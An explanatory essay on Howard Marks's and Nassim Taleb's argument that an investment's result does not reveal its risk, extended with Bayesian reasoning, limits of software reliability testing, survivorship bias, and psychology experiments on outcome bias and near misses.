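# Why a good outcome does not show that a bet was safe: Marks and Taleb on alternative histories

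## The argument in Marks's memos and Taleb's book

Howard Marks, an American investor, argues that nobody can measure the risk of an investment, even after selling it and counting the profit. The risk depended on the odds of everything that might have happened, but people can see only what did happen, and very different odds could have produced the same result.

Marks started as an equity analyst at Citicorp in 1969, co-founded the investment firm Oaktree Capital Management in 1995, and has set out most of his thinking on risk in memos to clients. Nassim Nicholas Taleb writes about probability. He drew on eighteen years on Wall Street for *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), a book about luck mistaken for skill. In *The Most Important Thing* (2011), a book based on his memos, Marks lists *Fooled by Randomness* among three works that did much to shape his thinking.

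### What Marks means by risk

Academic finance equates risk with volatility, the amount by which a price fluctuates. The usual measure is the standard deviation of returns, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each day's or month's return and the average return. Anyone who calculates it from the same past prices gets the same answer. In *Risk*, a memo dated 19 January 2006, Marks argued that academics chose this measure for convenience. Those who developed capital market theory needed an objective number that they could look up in the past and extrapolate into the future, and volatility met these requirements while most other kinds of risk did not.

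Marks doubts that investors care about volatility. In theory they demand a higher return from assets whose prices swing more, but he had never heard anyone, at Oaktree or elsewhere, turn down an investment because its price might fluctuate. Volatility also gives odd results as a measure of risk. A stock that rises unevenly from $50 to $80 is likely to show the same volatility as one that falls from $50 to $20, because the calculation ignores direction. A stock that climbs from $20 to $80 in a straight line counts as low in risk. If it then drops suddenly to $50, it counts as riskier than it was at $80, although a buyer now pays less for the same company.

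In Marks's view, investors fear losing money. In his 2006 memo, he defined risk as first and foremost "the likelihood of losing money". By September 2014, in *Risk Revisited*, he was emphasizing permanent loss. A fall in price does little harm to someone who can hold on until the price recovers. The loss becomes permanent if the investor sells during the dip, out of fear or need for cash, or if the asset never recovers. Marks gives volatility a smaller role, as a possible symptom of risk and as one particular form of it.

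Marks admits that this definition makes risk harder to measure, because nobody can look up the probability of a permanent loss in a table of prices. Experts can estimate it beforehand, and he thinks they do so "pretty well", but they cannot know it, just as a forecaster cannot know the chance of rain. He also makes the bolder claim that if risk means anything other than volatility, "it can't be measured even after the fact".

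### Taleb's alternative histories

The idea behind that claim is Taleb's. In *Fooled by Randomness* (2007 edition), he starts from what he calls a platitude, that one cannot judge performance in war, politics, medicine or investment by its results. He would judge it by the costs of the alternative, meaning what would have followed if events had gone differently. These other courses of events are the "alternative histories". Taleb notes similar ideas in other fields, including Leibniz's possible worlds, of which God selected one, and the "states of nature" in the economics of Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu.

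Taleb's illustration is a game of Russian roulette, in a passage that Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories* reprints. An eccentric tycoon offers you $10 million to put a revolver to your head, with one bullet in its six chambers, and pull the trigger. The game has six equally probable histories. You get rich in five of them and die in the other. Only one of the six takes place, and if you survive, the public sees only the $10 million. Journalists may admire you, and your family and neighbours may take you for a role model.

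The public does not see the revolver. Taleb calls the hidden source of outcomes the "generator", and he complains that almost every executive he met on Wall Street judged the signs of wealth without seeing it. In the tycoon's game of Russian roulette, at least, a thoughtful person can work out the five histories that did not happen, because the rules are known. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is one in six, whether or not the player survives.

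Someone who plays Russian roulette repeatedly will probably die, but if enough people play, an onlooker will still see winners. Taleb imagines 25-year-olds who play once a year until they are fifty, and describes the result as a handful of extremely rich survivors and a very large cemetery. Each player's chance of surviving 25 pulls is (5/6)^25, or about 1%. If a thousand people played, about ten would reach fifty, each with $250 million and 25 straight wins.

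Taleb does not count ten million dollars won at Russian roulette as equal to ten million earned by practising dentistry. Both sums buy the same goods, but the roulette money depended far more on chance. If the dentist's career were rerun under somewhat different circumstances, the income would probably be much the same, whereas the roulette player would die in one rerun out of six. For the same reason, Taleb refuses to call a lottery winner richer than a dentist, however much money each has.

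Taleb adds that reality is "far more vicious" than Russian roulette. Its revolver has hundreds or even thousands of chambers, so the bullet rarely comes up, and after a few dozen pulls the player forgets that it is there. With a thousand chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has a 96% chance of surviving three dozen pulls. A roulette player can count the six chambers, but "one does not observe the barrel of reality", so people can play without knowing it, under some name that suggests low risk. Marks quoted both points in the 2006 memo to support his own warning about what he calls the "improbable disaster". An investment exposed to a grave but very rare danger can look safer than it is.

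### How Marks used the idea, 2006 to 2015

Marks has said that he first thought about measuring risk in retrospect while writing the memo *Risk*. In its section on "Measuring Risk After the Fact", he calls Taleb's book "the bible on this subject". His example is Alexander the Great, whose battle plan succeeded in the circumstances that arose. Alexander may have foreseen those circumstances and prepared for them, or he may never have considered any others and got lucky. There may also have been a wiser general, with a plan more likely to work, whom random events defeated and nobody remembers. Marks calls him "Bob the Unlucky" and asks which of the two deserves to be in the history books.

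Marks adds that investors can live for years off one great coup, and that in a booming market the best results often go to those who took the most risk. Likewise, a failed investment may have been a reasonable venture that met with bad luck or a wild stab that deserved to fail, and the loss looks the same in both cases. He also gives the example of a weatherman who forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Whether it rains or stays dry, one day's weather is not enough to judge whether the forecast was right.

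Marks (2007) wrote the next version, *No Different This Time*, in December, five months after defaults on subprime mortgages had begun to spread through the financial system. He extended the idea from the individual investor to the use of history in general. Many things could have happened in each past case, he argued, and "the fact that only one did happen understates the variability that existed". The history people know is "only one version of what it could have been", so they can learn less from it about the future than they suppose. He credited this thought to Taleb.

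That memo also gives an example of a good record that did not last. The Swiss bank UBS had used "value at risk", an estimate of the worst loss a portfolio is likely to suffer in one day, since 1998. Before 2007, its trading losses had never exceeded the figure calculated the day before. In the third quarter of 2007, they exceeded it on 16 days, a quarter of the trading days in that period. Marks suggested that the measure might have been poor, the data faulty, or the sample period too short or untypical, or that the world might have changed, but he did not choose between these explanations.

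*The Most Important Thing* took up the subject in two places. The magazine *Institutional Investor* ran part of the chapter on understanding risk as *Cloudy with a Chance of Losses* (Marks, 2011). There Marks (2011) imagines buying something for $100 and selling it a year later for $200. The purchase may have exposed the buyer to great dangers that never materialised, and the profit would not show it. He adds three portfolios that would mislead anyone who judged them by their returns:

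- One can withstand 99% of all scenarios and fails because the remaining 1% occurs. It looks reckless, although its owner may have been cautious.
- Another does very well in half of all scenarios and very badly in the other half. The good half arrives, and onlookers conclude that it was low in risk.
- The last depends entirely on one odd development. When that development happens, people mistake "wild aggression" for conservatism and foresight.

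In each case, performance in the scenario that occurred does not show what performance would have been in the alternative histories, where the risk lies.

Marks gives Taleb fuller credit in the book's sixteenth chapter, "Appreciating the Role of Luck". In its opening, which circulated online as Marks (2011), *Book Excerpt*, he writes that some of these concepts had occurred to him before he read *Fooled by Randomness*, but that Taleb "put it all together for me and added more". He also writes that much of what investors achieve depends on chance. LeCompte's *A Few Notes on The Most Important Thing* quotes his advice, from the same chapter, to be suspicious of both good and bad results "until proved out over a large number of trials".

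*Risk Revisited* (2014) states the argument most briefly and clearly. Suppose someone buys an asset for $10 and sells it a year later for $20. A novice would say the profit proves the purchase was safe, while an academic would say it must have been risky, because nobody doubles their money in a year without running large risks. Marks thinks the return does not settle the question, because the buyer may have found an excellent, safe asset whose price was bound to double, or may have made "a risky dart throw that got lucky". Someone who invests in 2012 will know by 2014 whether they lost money and how much, but not what the probability of loss was when they bought. Likewise, seeing whether it rains tomorrow will not show what the chance of that rain was today.

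The 2014 memo also reprints the 2007 passage, beside a maxim that Marks attributes to Elroy Dimson of the London Business School, though in 2007 he had credited it to the financial historian Peter Bernstein: "Risk means more things can happen than will happen." Marks finds it useful to reverse the maxim: "Even though many things can happen, only one will." He compares investing to a lottery in which someone draws one ticket from a bowl. Good investors have a better sense of which tickets are in the bowl, but still only one is drawn.

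Nine months later, Marks reissued the memo with additions as *Risk Revisited Again*. The main addition is a long extract from a newsletter in which Bernstein asked whether a number can measure risk. Bernstein retells an exchange from 1703 between the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli and Leibniz. Bernoulli wanted to follow many pairs of men, one aged twenty and the other sixty, to find the probability that the younger would outlive the older. Leibniz objected that nature's patterns return "but only for the most part", and that no number of experiments can stop future events from varying. His objection goes further than the doubt raised by the $10 purchase, because it applies even when many outcomes are collected.

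Marks also restored the rest of the 2007 section on managing risk, which includes Benjamin Graham and David Dodd's observation in their textbook *Security Analysis* that investment losses bunch together at intervals. Between those intervals, a risky holding can show no losses for years. Elsewhere in the 2015 memo, Marks applies the point to American mortgages. Because a nationwide wave of defaults had never happened, investors became convinced that one could not happen, and then acted so imprudently that they brought one about. He makes a similar point about precautions when he says that nobody thinks it was a mistake to buy fire insurance in a year when the house did not burn down.

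Marks has held the same view since. In the CFA Institute's *How to Think About Risk* (2024), which summarises a series of his videos, he repeats that a profitable investment may have been extremely risky and may have succeeded through luck.

### The argument in steps

Marks makes the case through examples and never lays it out formally. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. The risk of a bet is the probability of a lasting loss as it stood when someone decided to take the bet.
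2. That probability concerns a whole range of possible outcomes, some of them losses, and how likely each one was.
3. Only one of those outcomes occurs.
4. The outcome that occurs is compatible with many different probabilities of loss.
5. The outcome therefore does not reveal what the risk was.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which the $10 purchase illustrates. If one asset had a 1% chance of a permanent loss and another had a 50% chance, but both sold for $20 after a year, the two sales would look identical, as would the two losses if both assets had become worthless instead.

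The steps also explain why Marks exempts volatility. A traded stock leaves a record of about 250 daily price changes a year, and anyone can later use the changes between purchase and sale to compute volatility in the academic sense. The probability of loss, however, is a property of what Taleb calls the generator, which leaves no such record.

### Judgment in place of measurement

Marks thinks investors can still form a sense of what might happen and how likely each possibility is, and that superior investors do this better than others. He wrote in 2006 that how much risk someone took is a matter for "skilled, subjective judgments", not precise ratios of return to volatility. He would rather have an order-of-magnitude estimate from an expert than an exact figure from a statistician who knows less about the investments.

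In the 2011 book, Marks judges risk mainly by how stable and dependable an asset's value is and how its price compares with that value. A weak company's stock can be a safe purchase if it is cheap enough, and paying too much can make even a fine company's stock dangerous. An investor can examine both factors before buying and review them after selling, whatever the result.

Marks is wary of models. In the 2006 memo, he borrows a list from Rick Funston of Deloitte of conditions that make a risk suitable for probabilistic modelling, such as recurring situations, known rules, stable conditions and a limited range of outcomes. Marks thinks hardly any description fits investing worse. For securities that trade often, he calls the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return above the riskless rate by the standard deviation of its returns, the best measure available. But he notes that it doesn't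 explicitly measure the likelihood of loss.

In the 2006 memo, Marks applies this kind of judgment to his own firm. Clients often asked whether the funds run by his partner Bruce Karsh, which bought the debt of troubled and insolvent companies, were risky. Marks weighed the broken promises of interest and repayment, the very wide range of possible outcomes, the illiquid holdings and the limited diversification against the extremely low prices Karsh often paid and the team's experience and skill. He also noted that in seventeen years no fund had lost money, and the funds together had never had a losing year. He wrote that these results supported the view that the funds were not risky, but added that the record does not indicate future performance.

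## What probability theory says an outcome can show

Marks's claim could mean that one outcome is not enough to establish how risky a bet was or, more strongly, that the outcome carries no information about the risk at all. Most of his examples support only the weaker claim, but in 2014 he also wrote that "nothing that happens tomorrow will tell you what the probability of rain was", which is the stronger claim if he meant it literally. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, supports the weaker claim and refutes the stronger one.

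### A single bet

To apply the rule, an observer takes the odds they gave a hypothesis beforehand and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Marks offers two explanations for the asset bought at $10 and sold at $20: a safe investment or a lucky dart throw. Suppose the safe investment had a 99% chance of a gain and the dart throw 50%, and the observer began by thinking the two equally likely. Then:

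- P(safe, given a gain) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 66%
- P(dart throw, given a loss) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.01) ≈ 98%

The gain raises the observer's probability that the bet was safe from 50% to 66%, which is some way short of proof, so the weak reading holds. The strong reading would require a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which Marks's definition of risk as the probability of loss rules out. Under that definition, two bets that differ in risk also differ in how probable a loss was, so the result is at least slight evidence for one over the other. It changes the estimate of any observer who was not already certain.

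The loss is also much stronger evidence than the gain, with a likelihood ratio of 50 compared with about 2. In his 2006 memo, Marks wrote that a successful investment may still have been risky, "and vice versa". He was right that neither result is proof, but his remark is too symmetrical as a guide to belief. The difference in strength grows as the risks get smaller. If one venture has a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster and another 1 in 1,000, a success is only about 1.001 times as probable for the safer venture, while a disaster is 100 times as probable for the riskier one.

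A loss is not always so damning. An observer who was 99% sure that the purchase was safe should still be about 66% sure after a loss. For the same reason, a general like Bob the Unlucky could keep most of his reputation after one defeat if he was known for careful planning. A loss is strong evidence only when one of the plausible hypotheses made losses rare. If the rival hypotheses were a 40% and a 50% chance of loss, neither result would shift belief much.

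The academic in Marks's story also has some reason to infer from the doubling that the purchase was risky. Doubling is a more specific outcome than a rise in price. If one safe asset in fifty doubles within a year and one dart throw in five does, doubling is ten times as probable for the dart throw, and seeing it should make an observer more suspicious that the purchase was risky. The single trade can't establish whether those proportions are right, because they describe assets in general.

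### Clean records

Several outcomes together can provide much more information than one. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of observing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Ten straight gains are about 926 times as probable for a method with a 99% chance of success as for one with a 50% chance. An observer who initially thought the two methods equally likely would be 99.9% confident, after ten straight gains, that the safer one was in use.

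Rare dangers stay hidden for much longer. A player with Taleb's 1,000-chamber revolver survives 100 pulls about 90% of the time. After seeing the player survive all 100, someone who had thought the gun equally likely to be loaded or empty would raise the probability that it was empty only from 50% to 52.5%.

Statisticians often use the formula in reverse, to find how large the risk could be without making the clean record surprising. They usually set the threshold for surprise at a probability of 5% and solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. The solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to small early trials of medical treatments. For 100 clean trials, it gives an upper bound on the risk of about 3%. In larger samples the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use this rule when no patient in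 a trial has suffered a particular harm. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975.

| Clean pulls | 95% upper bound on the risk per pull | Chance that a 1,000-chamber revolver leaves this record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 risk at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a one-in-a-million risk takes about three million. The 95% means that a risk above the bound would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, not that the risk has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. That probability would depend on what the observer believed beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that these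 two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, that the process does not change and that observers notice every failure. If 100 trials come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, they count as only ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 26%. American mortgages that had all come through the same good years amounted to far fewer independent trials than their number suggested, and the careless lending that followed changed the process. If observers catch only half of all failures, the risk could be as high as 6% even after 100 trials with no recorded failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how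 long.

### The limit in safety-critical software

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft and industrial plants. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much failure-free testing could support such a claim. They showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of completing another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

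Strong prior beliefs can shorten the wait, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, a tester who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must in effect believe in the million hours from the start. A good development method does not supply the missing confidence either. If n earlier products of a method all met their targets, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of missing its target.

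Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the frequent bugs turn up first and each later one takes longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires another long run without failures.

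Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the program checking the answers could be trusted. They also complained that people credited them with a fixed numerical limit, which they had never set because the strength of a justified claim depends on the system and the available evidence.

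Salako and Zhao (2022) later treated that doubt mathematically in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the few things an assessor is prepared to assert beforehand. In their example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. Every failure-free test adds confidence if the tests are independent, but if the assessor suspects that they may not be, confidence rises for a while and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate.

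Even a very good system should fail eventually. One that fails once in 100,000 demands has practically no chance of passing ten million independent tests. But tests that are too easy, or a checker that misses failures, can produce a clean record of any length. As the record grows, bad tests eventually become a more likely explanation for it than a good system. If the software may be simple enough to contain no faults, confidence in it does not collapse, but levels off short of certainty. An occasional isolated failure can leave the assessor more confident in the long run than no failures would, because it rules out the possibility that the results repeat one another.

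When a driving monitor brakes a car, no one can observe what would have happened if it had not braked. Salako and Muhammad (2026) therefore note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that "a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show braking was necessary", and they describe how engineers reconstruct the missing history by simulation. They also found that logs that record a failure, but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

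*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound remains valid even if developers check it after every test and stop when it looks low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. The basic version requires independent inputs from an unchanging source and correct labels for failures. Extensions allow for test tasks that differ from real use in known ways, and for an automatic judge that makes mistakes, provided people check some of its verdicts.

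### Testing the forecaster

In the 2006 memo, Marks wrote that nobody can assess a probability estimate other than zero or 100% "except over a very large number of trials". He is right to exclude zero and 100%, since one dry day refutes a forecast of certain rain. But one rainy day is weak evidence that a 70% forecast was right, because rain is only 1.4 times as probable if the true chance was 70% as if it was 50%.

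Over many days, one can check the forecaster's calibration by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. If the forecasts are right and the days are independent, 100 such days should include between about 61 and 79 rainy ones 95% of the time. Fifty rainy days would be strong evidence against the forecaster. Sixty-five would not settle whether the true figure was 60% or 70%, but about a thousand days of forecasts would easily distinguish the two.

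This tests a forecaster's overall practice but does not measure the chance of rain on any particular Tuesday. A forecaster who gave the long-run average every day could pass without knowing anything about tomorrow. For investors, the greater obstacle is the number of trials needed. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that estimating a 5% annual risk with a standard error of one percentage point would take 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or 475, years of data.

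### What finance can do about it, and Lo's fund

Finance researchers studied misleading track records before *Fooled by Randomness* appeared. In 1999, Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann compared national stock markets over the twentieth century, which in effect gave them a set of alternative histories. The United States had the highest return in their sample, so anyone who judged shares by the American record was relying on the best result.

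Taleb rejects much of quantitative risk management. Its defenders agree that one cannot measure rare events from a few recent years of prices, but argue that statistical tools remain useful when adapted to the purpose. In a stress test, for instance, a bank calculates what it would lose in a specified disaster. Taleb's own advice, to imagine the worst and judge how much one could lose, is much the same, and both methods depend on somebody thinking of the right disaster.

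Lo built a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that shows how far this reply holds. He ran its strategy on actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund lost money in 6 of those 96 months, while the S&P 500 index of American shares lost money in 36. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, against 0.98 for the index. According to Econbrowser, an economics blog, $100 million would have grown to $2.7 billion in the fund, compared with $367 million in the index. The fund made money every year. In 1998 it gained 87.3%, despite losing 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September.

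The strategy required no skill. Each month the fund sold put options on the S&P 500. These contracts oblige the seller to compensate the buyer if the index falls below a set level, which here was about 7% under the current price. The seller collects a fee in ordinary months and suffers a very large loss in a crash. No crash in the 96 months was bad enough to ruin the fund, and its returns showed little about what such a crash would do to it. Lo notes that the standard deviation of such strategies tends to be low, so investors who use it to measure risk may put an unusually large share of their money into them.

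A stress test would have exposed the danger. In January 1992, Lo's fund had $10.8 million in capital and had sold 2,300 options at an index level of 360 and 1,950 at 390, while the index stood at about 419. Each contract paid $100 per point. If the index had been 20% lower when the options expired in March, the fund would have owed about $16.4 million, far more than its capital. The index had fallen that much in a single day in October 1987.

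So a person who knew the positions could have worked out the risk without waiting for the loss, but that knowledge is hard to get. Hedge funds keep their strategies secret, and the strategy in Lo's second example creates the same kind of risk by buying and selling the shares themselves, so even a full list of holdings would not make the risk obvious. Selling insurance of this sort can be a reasonable business. Research has often found options overpriced, and catastrophe reinsurers knowingly take on similar risks and hold reserves to match.

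### When only the survivors are visible

In every calculation so far, the observer chose whom to watch before knowing the result. Suppose someone picks a 25-year-old who is about to start playing either Russian roulette once a year or a harmless game, and later finds the player alive at 50. Survival is certain in the harmless game and has about a 1% chance in Russian roulette, so survival is strong evidence that the game was harmless.

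Now suppose that a thousand people played and the observer meets only a rich survivor. A pool of that size is almost certain to produce at least one whether or not the game is deadly, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the strong reading of Marks's claim is very nearly true. The remedy is to count everyone who started. If only ten of the thousand survived, the observer can see that the game is deadly, which would not be clear from one survivor's 25 wins.

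Investors often lack that count, because few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed. Lo calculated how misleading selection alone can be. If 30 managers have no skill, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of them will on average show a ratio of 2.04, slightly higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners.

Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would survive to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that observers therefore tend to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented their own existence, an effect they called the anthropic shadow. Critics reply that survival is still evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed extinction, because survival was more likely if the danger was low.

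## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

An observer who does not know the odds of a bet can reasonably learn something about them from its result. But if you already know the odds in Taleb's game of Russian roulette, a player's survival gives you no reason to think better of the choice to play. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people who know the odds still rate a decision differently because of its result.

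Baron and Hershey reported the standard experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They distinguished two ways a result can affect how someone rates a decision. It can change the person's estimate of how probable the result was, which then changes the rating, or it can change the rating directly. Hindsight bias works in the first way. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a story had ended overestimated how probable that ending had seemed to people who did not know it. To isolate the direct effect, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds.

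### Operations and gambles

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical cases and rated the decision in each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Every student rated both versions, with other cases in between.

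On average, the students rated the physician's decision 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a good result. Students rated the success higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failure higher in 9.3%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

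The researchers asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

In the second experiment, 41 students used a finer scale, from −30 to 30, and showed the bias again. The experiment also tested whether the bias may arise because a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. The students' ratings of those arguments fitted this explanation when a physician had made the choice, but not when the patient had, so attention explains the bias only partly.

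A third experiment used a gamble for money instead of a decision about surgery, because students might have doubted that real medical decisions were so simple. Forty students judged a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. When he gambled, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The result of the gamble he declined is one of Taleb's alternative histories, and it affected the students' ratings as the actual result did, even though they already knew the odds.

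In the fourth experiment, 29 participants also predicted how competent each physician would be in future. They knew that the physician did not perform the operation and had only the information that they themselves had read. A good result still raised the predictions by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, even after the researchers excluded everyone who thought that results should count.

The last experiment included cases where the worse decision had the better result. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". A player who draws a red card from the mystery deck should expect more red cards in it and stay, but should switch after drawing a black one. In two of the four versions, the classmate started with the mystery deck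 and then switched, which was right after a loss and wrong after a win. Participants still favoured the winner. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### When a result may properly count

Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be useful evidence about a decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide them. If a patient dies and nobody will say what the physician knew about the risk, the death is some reason to suspect that the risk was high. Results can also improve later decisions of the same kind. Baron and Hershey suspect that people learn a generally sound rule, that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and then apply it where it does not fit.

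By this standard, an onlooker who thinks better of Marks's $10 purchase after the price doubles is not necessarily showing outcome bias, because the onlooker never knew the odds. The mistake would be to give one sale too much weight. The experiments suggest that this mistake is likely, since people who overweight a result even when they know the odds are unlikely to be more careful when they don't.

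*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on how to assess decision-makers, accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. In most one-off bets, the decision-maker lacks that information.

The students in the medical cases may have been influenced by the results because they doubted the stated odds. If they suspected that the true death rate was higher than 8%, a death gave them some reason to think so. Baron and Hershey acknowledge this possibility, and their fourth experiment offers a partial check. In some of its cases, one hospital study put the death rate at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to prefer either. Someone who gave the two studies equal credit should raise the estimated risk from 8% to 10%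 after a death. If the students reasoned this way, the result should have affected them more in these cases than in those with a single figure. The researchers found no significant difference, although with 29 participants they could easily have missed one. The roulette wheel provides better evidence against this explanation, because it left little room for doubt about the odds.

### Repeating the bypass case

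Twenty students are too few to show how large the bias is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. They reported the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large. The effect was 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

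*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found a similar gap and found it again in a later wave. Its published wording appears to pair the success with an 8% death rate and the failure with a 2% death rate. If so, people gave the lower rating to the decision with the better odds.

| Study | Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
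| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 692 people | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 692 people | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, first wave | Physician | 1.66 | 0.88 |

In the two larger studies, people approved of the operation less after a failure than after a success. Even after a failure, though, the average rating was above zero, meaning that on average people still thought the operation had been the right choice. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that did not learn the result, so we cannot tell from their data whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

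Aiyer and colleagues also found the bias, with a d of 0.64, among people who said that results should not count. This group had only 44 participants, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the other participants thought that results should count, whereas nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked said the opposite. Perhaps the online participants held a different standard, in which case most of them did not violate it. They may also have read the question differently. It asked whether they should take "the outcome" into account, and anyone who thought this included the operation's possible results would rightly say yes.

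Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, who reduced the bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People who treat it as a success may take the same risk again. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different.

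Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Two groups saw the same failure data, and one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The researchers concluded that its members felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. They had considered whether the group was revising the odds in light of the good results, as Bayes' rule would allow. They tentatively suggested that the feeling of safety comes from association, while an estimate of probability comes from following rules.

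When people don't know the odds, a near miss should often make them more worried. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs in 1% of months at one plant and 10% at another, and that half of all such faults cause a disaster. The chance of a month without a disaster is 99.5% at the safer plant and 95% at the other, so an observer who learns only that no disaster happened should feel slightly safer. But a month in which a fault occurs and luck prevents a disaster is ten times as likely at the more dangerous plant, at 5% compared with 0.5%. An observer who counts that month as a success will lower their estimate of the danger when they should raise it.

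The effect also appears with familiar hazards. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people bought less flood insurance after a near miss, and some bought none. In a second study, people who had escaped harm by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters behaved like the general public.

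Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led people to underestimate later dangers and take more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

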